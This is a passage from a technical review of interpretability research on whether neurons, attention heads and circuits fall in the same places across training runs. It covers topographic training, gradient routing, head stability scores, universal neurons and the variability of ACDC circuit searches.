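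This specialisation is looser than in the earlier layers. Features for animal parts in mixed4d typically had 40 to 60% of their strength in the 5×5 branch. That is still well above the branch's share of the neurons, since it is the smallest of the four. Bozoukov gives examples instead of a full catalogue. He concludes that specialisation is consistent across layers, and traces a circuit from animals facing left or right, through animal faces, to dogs' fur and legs. But these layers trained together and feed into one another, so their agreement doesn't show that separate runs would agree.

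### Networks with maps

Another way to give neurons a place is to arrange them on a grid and encourage neighbours to behave similarly during training. Neuroscientists build such topographic networks to explain why nearby cells in the cortex respond to similar things. Connections in the brain tend to be short, and a penalty on differences between neighbours is an easily computed substitute for a penalty on wiring.

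Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model similar to GPT-2 small with 784 units per layer on a 28×28 grid. The training loss added a spatial cost for each layer:

½(1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

Here *r* lists the correlation between the responses of each pair of nearby units, and *d* lists the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is zero when closeness on the grid correlates perfectly with similarity in behaviour. Training used no brain data, but the model developed patches of units that preferred verbs and patches that preferred nouns. These preferences scored 0.48 on a clustering measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.11 in a model trained without the spatial loss.

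*Topoformer* (2025) instead produces maps by restricting attention layers to local connections, without a significant loss of performance. Rathi and colleagues found no reliable patches for verbs or nouns when they tested it, though it did have patches that responded more to sentences than to made-up words. *TopoNets* (2025) trains both vision and language models with a simpler loss term, TopoLoss, which penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units.

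Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, asked whether TopoLoss makes a network easier to analyze. They trained small vision transformers on 100 categories of photographs, with three seeds for each strength of TopoLoss. For each of 20 categories, they took the 16 units that responded most strongly and copied their values from an image of that category into the model while it processed a different image. At the highest strength, this changed the model's output 2.79 times as much as copying 16 random units did, compared with 1.68 times in the ordinary model. The ratio at the highest strength was between 2.5 and 3 in each seed.

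The 16 units were barely clustered, though. They were 9.9 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.6 for random sets. The penalty seems to have concentrated a category's effect in its most responsive units much more than it gathered those units in one place. Single neurons also did not become more selective for particular categories.

Maps usually cost some performance. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, found a loss in an image network whose layers each sit on a simulated sheet of cortex, and two of the models above also did worse on at least one test:

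| Network | Test | With map cost | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues | Object recognition | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Ranka and colleagues | Object recognition | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| Rathi and colleagues | Grammar | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Rathi and colleagues | Language tasks after fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss discourages overfitting, which may explain the gain in the last row. They trained only one model of each kind, so a difference of this size could also come from the random seed.

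### Whether the maps repeat

A map removes most of the freedom to reorder neurons, but not all of it. All 100! orders of 100 neurons on a 10×10 grid (about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷) are equivalent until a penalty that depends only on the distances between neurons is added. Then only the eight rearrangements that keep every distance the same are equivalent: the four rotations of the grid and their mirror images.

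If the maps from different runs differed only by these eight symmetries, a patch in the top left corner of one map would be in one of the four corners of another. But the maps may differ in other ways too, because many different arrangements could be about equally smooth.

The general look of the map repeats across runs. Margalit and colleagues measured how smoothly the preferred angle of edges changes across one layer of their network. Their runs scored between 0.64 and 0.83, compared with 0.68 for the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and 0.28 to 0.39 for runs without the spatial loss. Pinwheels, the points around which all the preferred angles meet, had a density of 2.0 to 2.3 in every run with the spatial loss and 0.2 to 0.8 without it. These ranges show that separate seeds produce the same kind of map, but not whether the pinwheels fall in the same places.

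Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, compared the positions themselves. Their model learned to recognise faces, objects and scenes, and paid a cost for each connection that grew with its length. For a connection of weight *w* over distance *d*, the cost was

*d*²*w*²/(1 + *w*²)

They trained the model from several random starts. When this cost applied only within the simulated high-level areas, maps formed, but their layout differed between runs.

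They then added a similar penalty to the connections from earlier visual areas, which they arranged by position in the visual field. In training, faces and objects usually filled about 40% of the view, and scenes about 80%. Areas for faces now formed consistently across runs at the end of the map closest to inputs from the centre of the view, and areas for scenes at the opposite end. The fixed inputs gave the map an orientation, and the typical size of each kind of image determined the end where its area formed. This matches the argument in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that experience produces areas for faces and other categories but can't explain why they sit in the same place in every member of a species.

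A loss term on neighbouring units produces the same kind of map in every run, but the map's layout will only repeat if something outside it is also the same in every run. Most topographic language models have no such fixed reference. Rathi and colleagues even shuffled the grid positions separately for each layer, because the model otherwise kept the loss low by passing the same pattern from layer to layer. Two runs with different shuffles would have to be compared by grid position, since the same unit number would refer to different positions in each run.

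In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles images, sound and text, so that all its layers shared one continuous sheet. Patches for faces and scenes formed in the vision component's region of the sheet, and patches for speech and voices formed in the audio component's region. The architecture sets where the vision and audio regions are, so they would be in the same place in every run. Within the vision region, the map of the visual field lacked some features of a real one, which AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect is because the model has no anatomical markers. The results of Blauch and colleagues suggest that such markers would also help the patches land in the same places from run to run.

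### Removing the symmetries

A developer who wants functions in the same neurons every time can also make each neuron slightly different by design. In the earlier example with two neurons, neuron 1 had a weight of −1 on the second input and neuron 2 had a weight of 1. If we fix those two weights and let training change everything else, the neurons can no longer be swapped, because swapping them would put a 1 where the design requires a −1. A function that needs a positive response to the second input then has to go in neuron 2, whatever the seed.

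Lim, Putterman and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024). In one version, they fixed some of each neuron's weights at random constants. In another, they replaced the activation function σ, which normally acts on each neuron separately, with one that mixes the neurons in a fixed way. They could then average independently trained networks without first matching neurons and still avoid a loss barrier. Averaging this way usually fails with ordinary networks, so neurons in the same position in these networks probably have similar functions.

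That evidence is indirect, because a low barrier doesn't locate any particular circuit. The method also requires the fixed constants to be part of the architecture and identical in every run. If each developer drew new ones, the functions would again end up in different places. Because the fixed weights can't learn, the network loses some capacity. Removing a symmetry makes neurons different, but the difference may be too small to outweigh the effect of the starting weights.

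### Choosing where training data can act

Gradient routing sets the location directly, by controlling which examples can change which weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Normally, a training step subtracts a multiple η of the gradient *g* from each weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask *m* first:

*w* ← *w* − η × *m* × *g*

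The developer chooses *m* for each combination of weight and type of example. If *m* is 0, the example can't change that weight, though the network still uses the weight to process the example.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct them. They used a mask to route the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the list and 5 to 9 to the other, and each half came to represent its own digits. Because the mask is written into the training code, each half represents the same digits in every run. The mask treats all positions within a half alike, so the method fixes a function's region, but its exact place in that region still depends on the seed.

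They also used the method to remove knowledge from a language model, by routing chosen topics to a set part of the model during training and deleting that part afterwards. This worked even when they had labelled only some of the relevant text. Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that once the chosen part can predict text on a topic, unlabelled text on the same topic produces smaller errors, so other weights learn less from it. This resembles the competition between branches.

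A follow-up, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), tested this by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, routing gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than leaving the text labelled as biology out of training did. Restoring the removed knowledge by further training also took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

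Gradient routing requires someone to decide in advance what to localise and to label at least some examples of it, which is easier for biology articles than for a tendency like deception. It also isolates a topic less completely when the topic shares skills with the rest of the training data. For example, a model can learn to reason about chemical reactions from text that no one would label as biology, and the mask doesn't control where that ability forms.

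## How well heads, neurons and whole layers match across runs

Most language models have neither branches nor maps. Measuring how consistently their parts line up across training runs requires training the same model several times and comparing the results. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for the attention heads of small GPT-2-style models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*.

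The study covered 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without neurons, trained under one of two training rules. The other two were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, under each rule. Each small configuration was trained from 50 seeds and each GPT-2 small configuration from five, for a total of 1,210 runs. The small models were trained on 2 billion tokens and GPT-2 small on 9 billion, far fewer than were used for the Pythia models.

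### The stability score

Bali and colleagues compared heads across runs by their attention patterns rather than their outputs, because heads in different runs write in unrelated directions and comparing their outputs number by number would be useless. An attention pattern is a table of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. Its rows and columns are the prompt's tokens, so they mean the same thing in every run, and only the numbering of the heads has to be matched.

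Take the three-token prompt "the black cat" and a head in run A that always attends to the previous token. Run B has two heads in the same layer:

| | "the" attends to | "black" attends to | "cat" attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A's head | the 1 | the 1, black 0 | the 0, black 1, cat 0 |
| Run B, head 1 | the 1 | the 0, black 1 | the 0, black 0, cat 1 |
| Run B, head 2 | the 1 | the 0.8, black 0.2 | the 0.1, black 0.7, cat 0.2 |

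We measure the similarity of two patterns by their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their vector lengths. For head 2, the products add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5 and the lengths are 1.73 and 1.49, so the cosine is 0.97. For head 1, which attends only to the current token, the cosine is 0.33. It isn't zero because the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so every head has the same attention pattern for that token.

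The next step is to average the cosine over many prompts. Bali and colleagues used 100 varied prompts written by a chatbot. They then kept the best match in each of the other runs and averaged those. With two prompts, three runs and invented numbers for everything except the first column of run B:

| Compared with | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run B, head 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
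| Run B, head 2 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Run C, head 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Run C, head 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The best matches are 0.94 in run B and 0.75 in run C, so the head's stability is (0.94 + 0.75)/2 = 0.845. In general, if *s*(*h*, *h*′) is the average cosine between heads *h* and *h*′, and there are *N* runs, then

stability(*h*) = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ max *s*(*h*, *h*′)

where the sum runs over the other runs and the maximum runs over the heads *h*′ in the same layer as *h*.

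### The dip in the middle layers

In the Adam-trained model with eight layers of eight heads and ordinary neurons, the heads' average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. Other deep models had a similar dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

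For each configuration, Bali and colleagues scored the heads of one run against those of all the others. The dip's exact position in any one configuration may therefore depend partly on that run, but the dip appears in too many configurations to be the chance result of one seed.

The basic score compares heads only within the same layer, so it can't detect a head that has moved to another layer. Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the heads in every layer. Scores rose slightly, as they must when there are more candidates. Most heads' best match was still at the same depth. Best matches in neighbouring layers were more common for heads in the middle layers than for those in early and late layers.

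Bali and colleagues also compared heads from all the architectures at once. For each head, they measured how far apart its outputs were for different prompts, then drew a map that placed heads with similar sets of distances close together. The heads clustered by relative depth, which they take as a sign that relative depth matters more to a head's role than the number of layers does. The map is suggestive but not conclusive, because a head's outputs depend on what the residual stream contains when the head reads it. Two heads could be close together because their inputs are at a similar stage of processing, even if the heads do different things with those inputs.

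### How to read a score of 0.70

Bali and colleagues don't report how well two unrelated heads would score, so it's unclear whether a score of 0.70 is a good match.

Unrelated heads can score well partly because the method keeps only the best match. Suppose a head has no true counterpart in another run, and its similarities to the heads there are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The average similarity is 0.5, but the best of eight will be about 0.73, and the best of 16 about 0.76. This may help explain why Bali and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between the most and least stable layers in models with 16 heads per layer than in similar models with eight.

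The method also lets several heads match the same head in another run. If run A has three previous-token heads in a layer and run B has one, all three can score close to 1, although two of them have no counterpart of their own. Pairing heads one to one would lower these scores.

Common attention patterns are probably a bigger problem. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads frequently put all their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, which seems to work as an off switch. In one version of GPT-2 medium, the typical head wrote about a nineteenth as much from this marker as from other tokens. Suppose two heads each put 60% of their attention on the first token and the other 40% on completely different tokens. For each row of the pattern, the cosine is

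0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

So two heads that share only a tendency to attend to the first token could score about as well as the average head in layer 5. That shared attention would also be the part of their patterns that affects the model least.

Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within a single run and found that those in early and late layers were the most alike, while those in the middle layers were the most distinct. So in the most stable layers, a head would match many candidates almost equally well, and stability dips in the middle layers partly because the heads there are less interchangeable. A stability of 1.0 in layer 1 means that both runs have heads there with the same attention patterns. Each head may still lack its own counterpart in the other run, which a circuit would need if it depended on one particular head.

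The length of the prompts affects the score too. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths of between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. They think longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. But some of the fall is arithmetic. Compare a perfect previous-token head with a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens. For a prompt of *n* tokens, their cosine is

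√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The two heads behave the same way throughout, and the score still falls by more than half. Heads that truly match would keep a cosine of 1 at any length, so longer prompts mostly expose poor matches that short prompts hide. Layers whose heads match well lose less, which fits the sharper fall in the middle.

Given these problems, the search across all layers is better evidence about location than the stability score. If generic patterns were equally common in every layer and explained all the matches, a head's best match in an eight-layer model would be in the same layer only about one time in eight. The matches are strongly concentrated at the same depth, which shows that something about a head's attention is specific to its layer. That could still be a trait most heads in the layer share rather than the function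 of that one head.

The score also measures only where a head attends, not what it copies from there. Two heads that both attend to the previous token would therefore match perfectly even if one copied the token's identity and the other its part of speech.

### Whether the unstable heads matter more

Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For each layer, they then correlated the heads' stability with the rise in perplexity from removing them. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that removing the less stable heads there raised perplexity slightly more.

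Bali and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate. This goes beyond the evidence. A layer with eight heads gives only eight points, and a correlation between eight points must be stronger than about 0.7, positive or negative, before chance is an unlikely explanation. The trend across layers is more informative than any single correlation, but it too comes from the heads of one run per configuration. Removing heads one at a time would also understate the importance of any head that another can replace.

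### Weight decay

The two training rules were Adam and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If *a* is the change that Adam would make to a weight *w*, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay, then AdamW updates the weight to

*w* − η*a* − ηλ*w*

Weights that do nothing to reduce the loss therefore shrink towards zero.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The eight two-layer configurations provide no evidence either way, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

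AdamW made heads clearly more stable in all the models without neurons and in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with neurons, but only slightly more stable in the shallow models with neurons. Perplexity hardly changed, so the extra stability doesn't seem to make the models' predictions worse. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which fits the idea that runs diverge when these outputs grow unchecked.

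A less interesting explanation, however, is that weight decay raises the similarity by making each head's attention more even. A head turns its scores for the available tokens into shares of attention, and smaller query weights produce smaller scores, which bring the shares closer together. Suppose one head scores two tokens 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. Each puts 98% of its attention on the token it scores higher, and the cosine similarity between their attention patterns is 0.04. If weight decay halves all the scores, each head puts 88% on that token, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.27, even though the heads still attend mostly to different tokens.

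The same arithmetic could account for some of the link between large query weights and low stability. Checking whether AdamW also makes the heads within a single run more alike could help separate the two explanations. If it does, the score may be rising because attention is flatter; otherwise, AdamW is more likely to be causing separate runs to learn the same set of heads. Developers commonly train large language models with AdamW, so the AdamW results are the better guide to such models either way.

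### Whole layers

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream after each layer's attention heads had added their output, and found it consistently more stable than the heads. Training with AdamW made little difference to this.

The two results are on different scales. For the residual stream, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations between inputs and ignores the individual numbers in the stream. It makes a table of how similar run A's vectors are for each pair of inputs, makes the same table for run B, and measures how well the tables agree. If *K* and *L* are the two tables after centring, which subtracts the averages of their rows and columns, then

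CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is also a cosine, but it compares the two runs' tables of similarities between inputs. Rotating either run's residual stream doesn't change its table, so CKA can be high even if the two runs use unrelated directions, as the Pythia-70m runs did. The score for heads allows only for renumbering and requires a match for each head separately, while CKA treats the whole stream as one object. Two runs that divide the same work differently among their heads could have a high CKA and a lower head score, but the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure how much more consistent the stream is across runs. For a fair comparison, one could apply CKA to the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

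An older study of image-recognition networks used a similar method and found much less agreement. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of three designs, changing only the starting weights. They showed each copy 1,000 images from ten categories and recorded the distance between each layer's responses to every pair of images, giving 499,500 distances per layer. They measured consistency as the squared correlation between two copies' lists of distances.

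Consistency was high in the first layer and fell with depth. In one nine-layer design it dropped to 44%, although all ten copies classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of images correctly. In a second design it dropped to 71%. In AlexNet it fell to a low of 62% in one of the late layers, then rose to 84% in the layer before the output. The drop in the first two designs was about as large as the drop from training copies on entirely different images of the same categories.

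The later layers of the nine-layer design resembled their neighbours in the same training run more than they resembled the same layers in another run.

The copies differed mostly in how they arranged images within each category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category and compared only the distances between these averages, consistency in the last layer of the nine-layer design rose from 44% to 88%. Two copies might both place cats closer to dogs than to lorries, for example, but arrange individual cats differently. Averaging random groups of images instead of categories gave much lower consistency, so averaging alone doesn't explain the rise. Training a classifier rewards it for keeping the categories apart but hardly constrains the arrangement within each one. Consistency was highest early in training and fell as the copies became more accurate.

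Like weight decay, dropout made runs more alike, though developers use both for other reasons. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step. At a rate of 60%, it raised consistency in that layer from 44% to about 65%.

Changing the distance measure affected consistency more than dropout did. The same networks' layers were 44% consistent when distance was defined by correlation, but 74% consistent with ordinary straight-line distance. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that straight-line distance also reflects the overall strength of the responses, which can hide finer disagreements. We therefore can't tell whether the residual streams of Bali and colleagues' models are really more consistent than the layers of these image networks, or whether CKA is just a more lenient measure.

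The information in language models' layers also looks consistent across runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al.) used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, to track how Pythia models learn linguistic features. Apart from the outlier runs, learning was highly consistent across seeds. But researchers train a new probe for each run, so probe results can agree even if the runs share no directions in their activations.

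### Neurons that recur

Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens, then, for each neuron in one run, found the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other runs.

Unlike the stability score, their measure corrects for the luck of the best match. They also mixed the neurons of each layer together at random, which amounts to roughly rotating the layer, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. They then subtracted:

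excess correlation = average over runs of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 among real neurons and 0.20 among mixtures has an excess of 0.55. The mixtures contain nearly the same information as the real neurons, so a high excess shows that a single neuron in each run represents the same feature, not just that the feature is present somewhere in the layer.

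Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons met it, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160m, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't fully explain the differences, though, because Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small.

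A neuron that had a close match in one run usually had one in all of them. The gap between a neuron's best match in the most similar run and in the least similar run averaged 0.05 for all neurons and 0.11 for universal ones. So each run seems to learn the same set of universal neurons, rather than a random sample that happens to overlap with the others.

Universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. They also have typical depths:

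| Kind of neuron | What it does | Where in GPT-2 medium's 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word | Fires on one word or part of a word | Mostly layers 1 and 2 |
| Position | Fires according to the token's place in the text | Layers 1 to 3 |
| Previous-token | Fires according to the token before, such as a comma | Most often layers 5 to 7 |
| Syntax | Fires on features such as negation or plurals | No particular part |
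| Prediction | Makes a group of related tokens more likely | Increasingly common after the halfway point |
| Suppression | Makes a group of related tokens less likely | Mainly the very end |

The evidence for consistent depth is strongest for the last two kinds of neuron. Gurnee and colleagues identified these neurons from their weights in all five seeds and found that their distribution across layers was very similar in each. The distribution was also largely the same across five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is some of the clearest evidence that a function keeps its relative depth as models grow, and it makes sense because a model can't usefully adjust a prediction before it has formed one.

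A neuron's best match among all neurons in another run tended to be at a similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing only adjacent layers in future studies of larger models to save effort.

At the time, they took their low percentages as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers agreed and turned to sparse autoencoders, which have their own problems with consistency across seeds.

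### The return to neurons in late 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that neurons are far easier to understand than most of the field had believed. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

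*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly, and a short description was usually enough to predict when that would happen. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

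Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers of the same model.

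None of the main results in this work compares runs that differ only in their seed. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes to see whether neurons stay understandable as models grow. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron keeps its number, as in Llama-7B and its descendants.

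The new work doesn't overturn the figure of 1 to 5%, but it makes it harder to explain why so few neurons have a counterpart in another run if nearly every neuron has one main job. Different runs may divide the same concepts among their neurons differently. Cammarata found that a small image model may have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Two models of the same size could also divide cars differently, for example by make in one run and by viewing angle in the other. Hardly any neurons would then match, even though each would have a describable job.

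Gurnee and colleagues' similarity measure may also miss some matches. They correlated activity on all tokens, including the weak activity that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found to matter little. In newer models, neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so two neurons could do the same job when their activations have one sign but different jobs when they have the other, which would lower their correlation. This wouldn't explain the original result, because GPT-2's neurons can barely go below zero. Repeating the study on several seeds of a modern model, matching only strong activations and treating positive and negative ones separately, would show how much of the puzzle is due to the method.

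### Why heads can match by layer while a function moves

Bali and colleagues looked for the nearest counterpart of every head in a run and found that most heads have their best match at the same depth. Trott looked only at the head in each Pythia run that attends most to the previous token, and found that the layer of this head is only weakly consistent across runs. Both results can be true, since the second covers only one kind of head.

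The top scorer can change layers even when no head has moved. Suppose every run has a good previous-token head in layer 3 and another in layer 4:

| | Layer 3 head | Layer 4 head | Layer of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Run B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 4 |

Each head has an excellent match in the same layer of the other run, but the highest-scoring head is in layer 3 in one run and layer 4 in the other. A small difference between seeds is enough to change which head scores highest.

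If only a few heads change layers between runs, allowing matches across layers would barely raise the average score. Suppose one head out of 64 has its true counterpart one layer away, so that it scores 0.6 when it has to match within its layer and 0.9 when it doesn't. The average over all 64 heads would then rise by 0.3/64, or less than 0.005. The slight rise that Bali and colleagues found is therefore consistent with a few important heads changing layers.

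In both sets of results, the uncertainty is in the middle layers. In a six-layer model, layers 3 and 4 are at relative depths of 0.50 and 0.67, within the range where Bali and colleagues found the least stable layers and the most matches in neighbouring layers. Both sets of results make it reasonable to expect a head in the middle of a network to be in the same layer across runs, give or take one. Part of Trott's weak agreement came from comparing models of different sizes, whereas the stability score is only calculated between models of the same size.

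Heads can also take over from one another within a single run, as Rivière and Trott found in Pythia-14M. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The heads that filled a role in a circuit sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The same kinds of component and the same algorithms could also recur in models of different sizes. If the head that fills a role can change during one run, we shouldn't expect the same head to fill it in two separate runs, even when both use the same algorithm.

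Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their runs, which could be used to test whether previous-token heads move between layers from run to run, or whether similar heads form in the same layers each time and only their ranking changes. One could score every head in the 50 runs of an eight-layer configuration for attention to the previous token, then check whether runs whose top scorer is in one layer also have a close runner-up in the next.

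## When a difference in location is real and when the method produces it

If a researcher finds a circuit in different places in two training runs, the runs may really differ, or the method may have produced the difference. The head stability score avoids this problem by comparing every head, but researchers usually have to search for a circuit to locate it. They can measure how much the search itself varies by repeating it on one model. Any differences must come from the search or the prompts, because the model hasn't changed.

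### How a search prunes a network

ACDC, a widely used search method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, treats a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The graph for Pythia-160m has 11,467 edges.

The search uses pairs of prompts. The model can do the task on the clean prompt, while the corrupted prompt lacks the information it needs. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time, replacing the signal along each edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the pruned model's predictions *q* are from the full model's predictions *p*:

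*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)), summed over every possible next token *t*

If removing the edge raises *D* by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it out for the rest of the search. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

When a model has redundant paths, ACDC can find different valid circuits depending on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose either edge A or edge B is enough to carry the answer to the output. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still carries the answer, then keeps B because B is now essential. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A, and the resulting circuit works equally well.

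With ten such pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid circuits. Suppose each circuit also has ten edges that nothing can replace, for a total of 20. Two circuits picked at random will share those ten and, on average, five of the others. Their overlap, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, is about 15/25 = 0.6, even though both came from the same model.

This can happen even if ACDC always tests edges in the same order. Most redundancy is partial, so removing an edge does some harm, and how much depends on the prompts. An edge near the threshold may survive with one set of prompts but not another, and each removal changes how much the remaining edges matter.

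### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models read five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. They then had to predict the target, which an induction circuit can do.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training text. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five models and five conditions, they made three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

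In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but reliably above zero in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also consistently larger. These differences do not necessarily mean that the models process rare and common words somewhat differently.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges that appeared for only one band of word frequency, such as rare words. The added edges helped almost as much on the other bands. In Pythia-410m, they raised accuracy by 0.450 on their own band and by 0.434 on the others, so 96% of the benefit carried over. Across the five models, the figure ranged from 81% to 97%.

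The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to preserve the full circuit's accuracy, and in Pythia-1.4b they kept only 14% of it. But including the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the shortfall in every model with more than 70 million weights. On prompts from a different extraction in the same band, circuits had 0.990 to 1.017 times their original accuracy.

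In another test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into the model's processing of another. In models with more than 70 million weights, the answer followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

Low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms. If two searches of Pythia-1.4b share only about 38% of their edges, a similar overlap between models trained from two seeds would give no reason to think their mechanisms differ.

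The main heads were much more stable than the full list of edges. The set common to all conditions included every head that the researchers labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1b, and seven of eight in Pythia-410m. Edges found for only one band disproportionately involved heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. The reported layer of a circuit's induction heads is therefore more reliable than a comparison of whole circuits.

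Many studies would miss this variation because they test a circuit by keeping everything its components write, even along edges that the search removed. Testing this way restores many of the redundant routes, and it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.22 in Pythia-70m and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b.

### Whether the tests could have found a real difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the neurons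 from those layers did the reverse.

On these six models, the same procedure found clear differences. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the failure to find separate mechanisms for rare and common words more convincing, although a difference in a large pretrained model could be subtler than the one between copying and a memorised table.

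The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where 94 to 99% of the benefit from band-specific edges carried over. They also found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band when they used another search method, whose circuits for the copying task overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60.

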